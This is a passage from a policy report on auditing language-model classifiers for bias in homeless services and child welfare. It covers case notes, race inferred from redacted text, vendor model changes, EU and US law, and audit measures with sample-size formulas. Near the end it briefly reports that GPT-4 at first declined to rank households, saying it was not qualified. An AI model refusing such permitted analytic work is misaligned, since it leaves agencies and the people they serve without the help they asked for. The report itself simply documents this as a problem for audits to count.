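Chance can also affect the result. If a model changes its answer on 10 percent of records when an auditor reruns them unchanged, then changes on 10 percent of swapped records don't show that the swap had any effect. The auditor needs to compare the swapped records with reruns of the unchanged ones, and then check whether any changes beyond those seen in the reruns tend to go against one group.

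### How old the tested models are

Most of the models tested on real records are small and date from 2024. Pokharel, Rickman and Moon and their colleagues all ran models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on local computers because the records were confidential. Lee and colleagues used a secure outside service and could test a larger model. Google responded to Rickman's findings by saying that Gemma had already reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*.

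None of the tests on real housing or child-welfare records included models from late 2026, which are much more capable. But when Zhang and Coston had language models write code for risk models, the newer language models accounted for the effect of past decisions more often than the older ones. It would be surprising if a current model ranked households as erratically as the 2024 models did in St. Louis, or did worse than chance on Lee and colleagues' task.

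The findings about data should stay valid for longer. A better model trained on the outreach records would still learn to predict who got housing rather than who needed it, and its test set would still include about 14 women. A more capable model might also detect more hints of race in a family's neighbourhood or way of speaking. Finding out whether it uses them would require new tests on the exact version that the agency plans to run.

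## How language-model classifiers differ in data and in who controls them

The older audits tested tools that ran on survey answers or database fields, and the agency could usually find out how the tool worked. An LLM classifier would mostly read text that staff wrote, and an outside company might control the model. Some of the older findings apply at least as strongly to an LLM classifier, but others depend on having access to the tool or on the tool staying the same, and the agency might not be able to count on either.

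### Staff notes instead of fixed fields

A database field can show that a parent was in jail, while a case note contains what a caseworker saw, heard or thought and chose to write down. In the child-welfare data that Field and colleagues studied, an open case had 128 notes on average, and caseworkers wrote some of them specifically to justify a decision.

The main argument for using notes is that administrative records leave out important information. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, interviewed 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles. One pointed out that the homelessness database doesn't necessarily record which disability a client has. A man with a prosthetic leg and asthma can look the same in the data as a man with schizophrenia and serious lung disease, though they need very different support. A classifier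 that read their case notes could tell them apart. Field and colleagues' results also slightly support this argument. In their full test set, adding notes to a risk model reduced the gap between the shares of Black and White children it flagged from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

The researchers who first suggested adding caseworkers' notes to child-welfare tools later argued against it in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023). A caseworker may record that a child was bullied at school just because it happened that week, and software could mistake it for a sign of danger at home. The case for using notes is strongest for facts that someone can verify, such as a diagnosis, and weakest for impressions, such as whether a mother seemed cooperative.

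These tools already draw on staff opinion, though. Child-welfare agencies have used risk assessments since the 1980s and often feed the results into more complex algorithms. According to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022), a worker's opinion of risk may account for most of the variation in removals in some cases, even with a quantitative tool. The VI-SPDAT also depends on a conversation between a client and a case manager, so findings about it apply fairly well to case notes. Findings about the AFST and the AHA apply less well, because those tools rely heavily on jail, court and medical records that hotline and housing staff didn't write.

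### How much staff write about each group

Field and colleagues found no consistent racial difference in the amount of text. Referrals that mostly involved Black clients had 1,485 words of notes on average, compared with 1,324 for those that mostly involved White clients. Once a case was open, staff wrote about 51 words a day about Black families and 70 about White families. An agency that tests a classifier on hotline referrals therefore can't assume that the notes in open cases will be equally full.

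The amount of text also depends on who provides the service. One of Johnston and colleagues' interviewees said that some agencies in Los Angeles don't value the shared database, and that those agencies' clients would lose out if a matching tool relied on it. Another said that Hispanic people receive street outreach at lower rates than they experience homelessness. If so, there will be fewer notes about them, and some won't appear in the data at all.

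This makes the experience with the AHA's fallback survey more relevant. Allegheny County's thin records had a known cause, such as a recent move to the county. Thin case notes could also reflect a busy caseworker or a small charity with no data staff. In housing, a person with few notes would probably seem to need less help. But in Field and colleagues' child-welfare test, the model treated the existence of notes as a sign of risk, so a family without any had an advantage.

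### Signs of race and disability in the wording

A model may be able to infer race from an agency's notes even after the agency removes names and racial terms. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained models on nursing notes from two hospitals after deleting terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". The best models distinguished Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78. Forty-two physicians couldn't do so accurately from the same redacted notes. A supervisor who sees no sign of race in a file therefore can't conclude that a classifier is unable to infer it.

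Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others came from nurses' wording. Adding a phrase that described a family as "loving and caring" changed one model's prediction from Black to White.

Prosecutors in California must make an initial charging decision from a police report with names, racial terms and mentions of skin colour redacted. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they built that uses a language model to remove these details. They also estimated how well race could be predicted from 1,445 police reports by comparing reports on White and non-White suspects from the same county.

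| Information available | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After the removals California requires | 0.702 |
| After also removing locations and more physical details | 0.627 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

Prosecutors need the basic facts, so 0.529 is a realistic minimum. The extra removals therefore eliminated this share of the avoidable signal that California's rule leaves in:

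$$\frac{0.702-0.627}{0.702-0.529}\approx 43\%$$

These estimates depend on the software removing everything it is supposed to. In a separate test on longer reports, bc2's first version left at least one racial clue, such as the abbreviation "B/M", in 30 percent of them. Corrections reduced this to 6.7 percent. Walia and colleagues also think some clues should stay, such as a victim's words in African American English, because a prosecutor needs an accurate quotation. For the same reason, a child's account of what a parent did should stay in the child's own words.

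Replacing the notes with a summary wouldn't remove all the clues to race either. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), race was still partly predictable from hospital summaries written by a language model, even though the summaries rarely mentioned it. The remaining clues probably included medications and social history.

A model that can infer race doesn't necessarily treat people differently because of it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine language models 620 invented résumés with identical language skills and only indirect signs of ethnicity. The models identified the intended group about 76 percent of the time on average, yet their scores for the groups differed only slightly. A large gap appeared when the models had to choose between two résumés, but when they could declare a tie, most models did so at least 94 percent of the time.

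The risk is probably greater if the agency trains a model on past decisions. In a simulation by Adam and colleagues, models trained on redacted notes reproduced existing racial bias in treatment decisions.

If clients type answers into an online form, the way they write can also affect the model's output. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for government benefits, even though the eligibility rules did not depend on gender.

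Disability may be easier to detect from caseworkers' notes than it was with the AFST, because the notes can mention private treatment that the county's database lacked. In Field and colleagues' data, "therapist" and "anxiety" were more common in referral notes about White families. The ACLU's finding about private treatment may therefore not apply to language-model classifiers, but its broader concern about penalising parents for treatment does.

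On race, the precedent becomes stronger, because notes contain more indirect signs of race than the AFST's database fields did.

### Missing group records and unseen training data

An auditor needs to know each person's group to compare error rates between groups. The county that Field and colleagues studied had no race on record for 11 percent of clients. When the team sorted referrals by the race of most clients on each one, it had to leave out 19 percent of referrals, nearly all because race was mixed or unknown. The problem would be the same for an LLM classifier, because replacing the scoring tool would not change these records.

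An agency might be tempted to fill the gaps with a language model. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) proposes this for research where only names and locations are available. But wrong guesses would hide disparities, just as errors in existing race records do. Suppose a share $e_A$ of the people labelled as Group A really belong to Group B, and a share $e_B$ of those labelled B really belong to A. If the errors are unrelated to how the classifier treats people, then

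$$\text{measured gap}=(1-e_A-e_B)\times\text{true gap}$$

With 15 percent of each group mislabelled, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7. An auditor should therefore test the guesses of race on people whose self-reported race is known.

The bigger difference is in the training data. The ACLU could study the records behind the AFST, and the CESTTRR team could alter its own training data to narrow a racial gap. An agency that buys a general-purpose model usually can't inspect the text used to train it, and that text can introduce biases that aren't in the agency's own records. Rickman rejected one of three programs for measuring the tone of care records because it scored otherwise identical records differently when he changed the person's gender.

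If an agency trains a language model on its own cases, the older methods for checking labels and training records still work, but only for what that training adds. The agency has to test the model's answers to check what the model learned before then.

### Who controls what

The table compares the VI-SPDAT in Los Angeles, Allegheny County's two models, and a language model that an agency uses through a vendor's online service.

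| | VI-SPDAT | AFST and AHA | Vendor's language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The local homelessness agency | The county | The agency, but a vendor's update can shift it |
| Who sees the score? | Case managers and the staff who match people to homes | Hotline staff for the AFST, housing staff for the AHA | Whoever the agency chooses |
| Who may override it? | The staff who match people to homes | Supervisors for the AFST; housing staff have little room | Whoever the agency chooses |
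| Who can change the tool? | Its developers and the local agency | The county and its developers | The vendor; the agency can change its instructions |
| Who can contest the result? | A client can retake the survey | Families have no clear way to do so | The agency decides, but families rarely see the notes |

These rights can change while the tool stays the same. In July 2024 LAHSA took over matching people to supportive housing from staff in eight local areas. It also stopped using the VI-SPDAT to rank people, and now uses the score to decide who is eligible. Some influence is informal. One of Johnston and colleagues' interviewees said staff have to comply when a politician asks them to house someone, whatever that person's score. An audit of scores alone would miss such influence with any tool.

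The threshold is the least obvious difference. With the AFST, the county sets the threshold as a score between 1 and 20. If a language model answers only "investigate" or "screen out", the threshold depends on how the model applies its instructions. Suppose the audited version answers "investigate" for 30 percent of referrals and an updated version does so for 36 percent. A county with 12,000 neglect referrals a year would then get 720 more recommendations to investigate, although nobody at the agency had decided to be stricter.

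### When the person who decides also writes the notes

Unlike the tools in Colorado, a classifier that reads the hotline notes would get much of its evidence from the screener who recommends a decision.

Staff already adjust the information behind scores. Three of Johnston and colleagues' interviewees thought VI-SPDAT scores were inflated because clients and case managers know that a high score can lead to a home, and one spoke of "fluffed up" answers. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child-welfare workers changed what they entered to get around results they considered wrong. With free text, a worker could do this by choosing a stronger word, which an auditor would find hard to detect.

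Screeners can also influence the result without intending to. A screener who believes that a child is safe will probably write notes that make the child sound safe. The classifier may then rate the child as safe because of those notes, and the screener may take the rating as independent confirmation.

Suppose the screener and the classifier each miss a share $m$ of the children in danger, and let $\varphi$ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

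$$m^2+\varphi\,m(1-m)$$

If the tool and the staff each miss 30 percent of children at risk and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same 9 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 19.5 percent. If they always miss the same children, it is 30 percent and the second check adds nothing. A tool that reads what staff wrote may share their mistakes, so evidence that staff catch a tool's mistakes is a weaker precedent when those same staff check it.

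Tests on past notes have a related weakness, because staff wrote those notes before any classifier read them. Once staff learn which phrases lead to a flag, they may write their notes differently, and the classifier's error rates may change as a result. The inflated survey scores in Los Angeles show that this is a practical risk. An agency would have to repeat its tests on notes written after the launch.

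### When the vendor changes the model

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long a bias audit stays accurate. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and repeated it a year later.

By then, the providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The replacement models also had this preference, to different degrees. In one, it affected whether the founder got any money rather than how much. An agency that relied on the first audit would have known the direction of the bias but not its current size.

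Hidden changes also affect open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single word and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible words. The study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. An open model therefore stays fixed only if the agency, or someone it trusts, runs an unchanged copy. A shift in these probabilities doesn't prove that any classification has changed, but it is a reason for the agency to test again, and checking for it costs little.

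California's prosecutors may soon have to replace GPT-4.1, the model that runs their redaction program, bc2. They used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025, and Walia and colleagues published their validation of it in September 2026. In October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, though its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The shutdown date may differ if prosecutors use the model through another company. Once the model changes, the published error rates will no longer apply to the program in use.

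An agency that trains a vendor's model on past cases has even less control. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions customers have trained from it. It closed self-service training to new customers in May 2026, and in January 2027 it will stop letting existing customers start new training.

A newer model isn't necessarily fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in the people that five OpenAI models invented. Bias fell on most measures between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but progress across all five models, up to GPT-5, was uneven. These results are a reason to test a replacement model, but not evidence that it will do worse, because invented people are a poor substitute for real referrals.

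Audits of earlier tools could also become outdated. About three months after launch, Allegheny County replaced the AHA version that Eticas had tested. But the county chose when to replace it and could have run both versions on the same records. An agency using a vendor's model may have only a few months to compare versions, or may not know that the model has changed. Pokharel and colleagues also found that a model can rank the same households differently from one run to the next, so the comparison needs several runs of each version.

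### What policymakers and families would accept

Johnston and colleagues' interviewees were mostly open to AI in housing decisions. They discussed a statistical model that assigns people to one of three queues for help, not a language model. Ten had mixed feelings beforehand, and four were more positive afterwards. Only one person was opposed, both before and after, and said a computer would sever a human connection.

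Most wanted staff to stay involved and treat the tool's answer as one source of advice. One warned that a suggestion can become a rule when staff are rushed and stressed. Several distrusted the records such a tool would learn from, calling them "horrible" or "messy". Some preferred less risky uses, such as finding every building a client qualifies for or showing case managers which forms are missing.

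The policymakers interviewed did not agree on what fairness should mean. The researchers showed them two versions of the model, one that gave racial groups supportive housing at equal rates and one that equalised the rates at which groups left homelessness. One interviewee preferred equal housing rates because past outcomes partly reflect whom the system had chosen to help. Another objected that not everyone needs supportive housing. An agency can't expect that consulting policymakers will settle which measure to use.

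These views come from a fairly senior group of 13 people, only two of whom had been homeless themselves. The researchers recruited them through a contact at LAHSA. The interviewer showed them the model's projected benefits without explaining its technical assumptions, which may have made some participants more favourable to the model.

Research on affected families is less favourable, though it mostly concerns older risk models. Field and colleagues report that community members object to these models because they can't contest the input data or the resulting score. Moon and colleagues describe earlier workshops and reviews that criticised child-welfare tools for focusing on a family's problems and ignoring its strengths.

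Using case notes would strengthen the first objection. Parents usually know whether they have a criminal record, but they rarely know what a caseworker wrote about them and have no way to correct it. An agency could let them read and dispute the passages a classifier relies on, but it would have to withhold some, such as those identifying the person who made the report. It would also need a reliable way to tell which passages affected the classifier's answer. Field and colleagues point out that text-processing systems are harder to interpret than the statistical models families already object to.

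## What the law requires before such a tool is used

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and US federal AI policy would not in practice make a city or county test an LLM classifier for disparities before using it on homeless people or families. The EU's duties start in a year. Colorado is dropping its duties, which a court had already blocked, and the federal policy covers only federal agencies. Discrimination law still applies, but mostly after someone complains.

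### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance, so a classifier that ranks homeless people would very probably count. It is less clear whether a child-welfare hotline's tool would count, because the hotline decides whether to investigate a family, not whether the family qualifies for a service.

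The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A city could therefore launch a classifier in November 2027 and have almost three years before the duties applied, and a city that bought the same unchanged product in 2029 could also have until August 2030. For an LLM classifier the exemption might end sooner, since a vendor's switch to a new model could count as a significant change.

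The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Providers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and correct them. They must also document how accurate the system is for the groups of people it is meant for. The Act doesn't specify those groups or a measure of disparity, so two providers could report quite different figures and both comply.

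An agency may itself be the provider. If it instructs a general-purpose model to rank homeless people, it has turned a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is. The original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. An agency should therefore read the vendor's terms before it plans an audit.

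Public deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The agency must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency notifies a national regulator of the results, and a summary goes into an EU database. None of these steps requires an error rate, so an agency could name single mothers as a group at risk and describe the risk in words without running the classifier on any past cases. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office is to write a questionnaire for these assessments. The office could use it to request figures by group but doesn't have to.

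The amendment did remove one obstacle to testing. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, but the new Article 4a lets deployers use such data to detect bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The article already applies, but it "does not create any obligation" on deployers to test. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data. Read literally, this ban could prevent an audit like the ACLU's, which relied on a county giving records to outsiders.

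### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 law was the nearest American equivalent. It would have required measures to prevent algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the law's enforcement on April 27, 2026, two months before it was due to take effect. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement with none of those requirements (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*).

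The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law requires deployers to tell people when automated technology influences an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, deployers must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision. Deployers must keep records for three years. The law does not require anyone to compare results between groups.

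The law covers decisions about "essential government services and public benefits", which should include an offer of supportive housing. But it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado" and doesn't specify whether a county agency counts. The Colorado counties that score hotline reports can also argue that investigating a family neither grants nor denies it a service.

Developers must notify deployers of updates likely to change a tool's output, which would help with the hidden changes to language models that make old audits unreliable. But this duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the tool for such decisions, so a county that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model might never get a notice. The law also leaves out tools that only summarise information for a person to review. It would not apply, for example, if caseworkers read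 summaries that left out more about women's health than men's, as Gemma's did in Rickman's test.

The right to correct data also does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores". A parent could dispute the date of an arrest in the case notes, but probably not a caseworker's impression that she was uncooperative.

Colorado did keep liability for discrimination under its older laws. Courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Both therefore have a reason to test, even without a duty to.

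### The federal memorandum

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires tests before an agency uses a "high-impact" system. A system is high-impact, even with human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to housing. Allegheny County replied to critics of the AFST by noting that staff can override the score. Under M-25-21, that reply would not exempt a federal agency from testing.

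An agency without access to the model must send it queries and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers civil rights and describes what the data contain about legally protected groups. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment. The agency continues testing after launch and must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

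These requirements are sensible, but they don't include any particular comparison between groups. An agency could arguably comply by testing overall accuracy and discussing discrimination in general terms. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers but not their test results.

M-25-21 covers the federal executive branch, not state and local agencies, and its definition of an agency excludes even the government of the District of Columbia. HUD would have to follow it if HUD itself used a classifier to decide who gets public housing. The memo does not apply to a county that uses HUD money to rank homeless people, because the county is running its own tool.

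A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave federal agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance with its principles when they buy language models. The principles concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so a model could satisfy them and still miss far more women than men.

### Disparate impact

A policy has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more. Under some American laws, the organisation responsible is liable for that effect even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless it can justify the policy. This part of discrimination law best fits the older audits, because they mostly found unequal results rather than intent.

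HUD's 2013 regulation under the Fair Housing Act set out a test for claims that a practice has an unequal effect. The plaintiff must first show that the practice causes the effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

The Los Angeles review contains evidence of that last kind, because its new scoring was more accurate than the old survey and had a much smaller racial gap. An agency that kept the old survey after seeing those results would struggle to defend it, though its lawyers could point out that the gap narrowed because results for White people got worse.

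The test specifies no measure and no minimum gap. By contrast, the 1978 federal guidelines for employers treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, the Los Angeles survey would just pass for adults, because Black people reached the top band at 0.81 times the rate of White people, but it would fail for young people, where the ratio was 0.69. The rule is easy to apply, but it compares only selection rates, so it can't detect unequal false negative rates.

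Since 2025 the federal government has sought to eliminate disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to do so as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In September 2025 HUD announced that it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026 it proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving the test to the courts (HUD, 2026). The proposal was still pending on April 27, 2026 (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*).

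Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, which includes most child-welfare agencies. The main change for federally funded programmes came on December 9, 2025, when the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulation. HUD and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have separate Title VI regulations, which this change does not by itself alter. But private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so enforcement is up to federal officials, and the president has told them to abandon it.

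Housing claims have a stronger legal basis. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes. HUD can't undo that ruling by deleting a regulation, so a person denied housing because of a biased ranking could still sue. Some state laws go further. California's housing law has its own ban on discriminatory effects, and a 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to assess AI systems for disparate impact before using them.

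People need help to go to court, though, and that help is getting scarcer. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes repeated federal attempts to cut funding for local fair-housing groups. These attempts forced some groups to close temporarily and most to cut services. The groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. More than 55 percent concerned disability, a trait that most of the housing audits barely examined.

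### Disability law and the Allegheny inquiry

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments whether or not they get federal money. In 2024 HHS added a section on child welfare to its Section 504 regulation. As issued, the section forbids decisions based on stereotypes or generalisations about whether a parent with a disability can safely care for a child. It doesn't require agencies to test their tools or calculate error rates.

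It is unclear how this rule applies to a score. If a record of mental-health treatment raises a family's score, as it could in the AFST's 2021 version, a parent could call that a generalisation about disability. The county could answer that the model learned the pattern from real cases and that staff consider each family individually. In a finding against Arizona's child-welfare agency, the Justice Department (2024) objected that concerns about one mother were "based on stereotypes and speculation, not specific things the mother did". That finding was about human decisions, not an algorithm.

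The Justice Department had also been scrutinizing the AFST, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). Robin Frank, a family lawyer, had filed a complaint in October 2022 for a client with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. According to Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families*, unnamed officials worried that the tool relied too heavily on skewed historical data, which could entrench old biases against people with disabilities. A county spokesman said he was not aware of any complaints.

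Almost four years later, the department does not appear to have announced a finding, a settlement or the end of the inquiry. The lack of an announced outcome is not evidence for or against the tool, and it leaves other agencies without guidance on whether a tool may use health records to raise a family's score.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Testing before use | Publication | Named measure or subgroup | Monitoring after launch |
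|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Providers check for bias; public agencies assess risks to rights | Summary of the rights assessment | No measure; the groups depend on the system's use | Yes |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | No | Notice that the tool is in use, but no test results | No | No |
| M-25-21, federal agencies only | Yes, but no specific comparison between groups | Waivers, but no test results | No measure; refers to legally protected groups | Yes |
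| HHS disability rule for child welfare, as issued in 2024 | No | No | No measure; covers disability | No |
| Fair Housing Act, disparate impact | No, but test results can be evidence in court | No | No measure; covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin | No |

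## Which measures and subgroup analyses an audit before use should contain

The law largely leaves the choice of disparity measures and subgroups to the agency. The older audits and the language-model tests support including ten items in an audit before use. Some of that support comes from tools very different from language models, so the last column shows a rating of how well it applies to them.

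| Item | What to report | Earlier finding | Support for an LLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | False negative and false positive rates by group, at the cut-off staff will use | The AHA missed more single women than single men | Strong: anyone can count any tool's mistakes |
| Calibration | Outcome rate by group for each score or category | The same AFST score meant different removal risks for Black and White children | Moderate: many classifiers give only a category |
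| Selection rates | Share of each group flagged, then eligible, then offered a place | Equal AHA scores did not bring equal service rates | Strong: the eligibility rules stay the same |
| Missing data | Share of each group with thin files, unusable answers or a fallback assessment | White people used the AHA's fallback twice as often as Black people | Moderate: notes are thin for other reasons |
| Subgroups | All items by race, gender, disability, age, veteran status, household type and chosen combinations | Black women had the lowest scores on the HPT | Strong on the need to look, weak on who will do worse |
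| Label | Error rates recalculated with other outcomes | Coston and colleagues' better model looked badly calibrated on recorded outcomes | Strong: the outcome records are the same |
| Repeats | Share of answers that change on a rerun or a reworded prompt, by group | Two runs of one model ranked St. Louis households differently | Direct, but from small, old models |
| Swap tests | Changes beyond those that reruns produce | Gemma left more out of women's summaries than men's | Direct, but few tests used real case files |
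| Silent trial | Results on live cases, hidden from staff | None in either field | Weak: the evidence comes from hospitals |
| Present practice | The same measures for the current tool and staff | New scoring in Los Angeles beat the old survey | Strong: the method doesn't depend on the tool |

### Which error comes first

An agency that reports many measures will usually find a few that look good, so it should decide before the test which one matters most. In *KAISEN*, a method for auditing medical risk models, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) choose the main measure by asking what staff do with the score and whom each mistake harms. For a score used to decide who gets extra help after leaving hospital, they give priority to measuring missed patients, because a false alarm mostly takes up staff time.

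The false negative rate should be the main measure in an audit of a housing tool, because a person the tool misses may lose the chance of a home. The auditor should set the cut-off so that the classifier selects as many people as the agency has places for. Otherwise a developer could lower every group's false negative rate by flagging more people than the agency can house.

The main measure is harder to choose in child welfare. In the developers' test of the AFST at a cut-off of 16, for every 1,000 children investigated, the tool would have missed about 60 whom courts removed from home and flagged about 174 who stayed at home. If a classifier recommends investigations, the main measure should be the false positive rate, because needless investigations are the more common mistake and the tool itself brings the state into those families' homes. But one missed child can matter more than many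 needless visits, so the agency should also set a maximum false negative rate for every group and reject any version that exceeds it. If the classifier can close referrals without a person reading them, the main measure should be the false negative rate, because nobody would catch its misses.

Both error rates depend on the cut-off, and agencies change their cut-offs, as Allegheny County did with the AFST. An audit should therefore also report error rates at nearby cut-offs.

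An audit should also check calibration at the scores where staff make decisions. If single adults need a 10 to get a home, calibration at 3 hardly matters. Roy and colleagues report the largest calibration error at any point on the scale alongside the average, because the average can be low even when the error in one range is large. Improving calibration may not narrow the gap in error rates between groups. In their simulations, recalibrating scores separately for each group narrowed that gap in only 19 of 48 runs, while giving each group its own cut-off narrowed it in all 48.

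### Missing records and missing answers

Before testing the AHA, Castillo and colleagues dropped 527 of 5,550 records as incomplete, mostly because race was missing. The audit therefore has no error rates for nearly a tenth of the people assessed, who may well differ from the rest. An auditor can instead treat "race unknown" as another group.

The AHA also entered a zero where it had no medical records, so a person whose treatment was missing from the county's data looked the same as a person who had never been ill. A language model could likewise treat missing health information in case notes as a sign of good health. An auditor could test for this by deleting the health passages from two copies of each file in a sample, adding a sentence to one copy saying that the person is healthy, and comparing the scores.

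A language model sometimes fails to give a usable answer. Pokharel and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 at first declined to choose between households, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, and that a DeepSeek model often went off topic. They asked again until they got a usable answer. If an agency's software retries automatically in the same way, the agency might never learn that files about domestic violence, for example, needed five attempts. The audit should count first-attempt failures by group and test whatever the agency plans to do when the retries run out.

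### Choosing groups and combinations

The AHA audit shows why veterans belong on the list of subgroups. Among single people who later went to jail, the tool missed 79 percent of veterans and 60 percent of others. The gap is about 2.9 standard errors, even though only 43 of these people were veterans. Castillo and colleagues suggested using a separate rule for veterans instead of relying on the score.

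For families they concluded the opposite, that the tool "overprotected" veterans, because it missed neither of the two who later went to jail and neither of the two who later had a psychiatric stay. With no misses in two cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false negative rate runs from 0 to 84 percent.

Combining traits quickly makes groups small. Three racial groups, two genders, three age bands, and yes-or-no answers for disability, veteran status and children make 144 combinations. The 5,023 complete records in the AHA audit would average about 35 people per combination, about seven of them with the outcome if the rate is 20 percent. Testing all 144 combinations at the usual 5 percent level would also produce about seven false alarms even if the tool treated everyone alike.

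An agency should choose a few combinations of characteristics to examine before the test, based on earlier findings and on what staff and clients expect to go wrong. Black women, Black families and mothers with a disability would be sensible choices for most agencies. The agency can still search other combinations for unexpected disparities, but it should use new cases to check any it finds before believing them.

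### How many people an audit needs

Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result can mean three things: there is no disparity, the auditor looked in the wrong place, or the group was too small. An auditor can rule out the last by calculating the sample size in advance. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false negative rates $f_a$ and $f_b$ at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

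$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[f_a(1-f_a)+f_b(1-f_b)\bigr]}{(f_a-f_b)^2}$$

Here $n$ counts only people who had the outcome, because only they can be false negatives. Dividing $n$ by the outcome rate gives the number of people to assess.

| False negative rates to tell apart | People with the outcome, per group | People assessed, per group, if 20% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 65% | about 95 | about 470 |
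| 45% and 55% | about 390 | about 1,950 |
| 45% and 50% | about 1,560 | about 7,800 |

An audit needs four times as many people to detect a gap half as large. The AHA audit included 414 Black and 373 White single people who had a psychiatric stay. That was just enough to detect a ten-point racial gap, and it took 15 months of records from a fairly large county. An agency that assesses 400 people a year, half from each group, would need almost ten years of records for the same test.

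With fixed data, the question becomes how small a gap the test could detect:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{f_a(1-f_a)}{n_a}+\frac{f_b(1-f_b)}{n_b}}$$

For psychiatric stays, the AHA audit had 30 single veterans and 780 others, so it could reliably detect only gaps of about 26 points or more. The measured gap of 14 points therefore neither proves a problem nor rules one out. In Pokharel and colleagues' St. Louis data, 68 of the 325 single adults received intensive housing help. If an audit studied an outcome that 68 people had, split evenly between two groups, the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be about 34 points.

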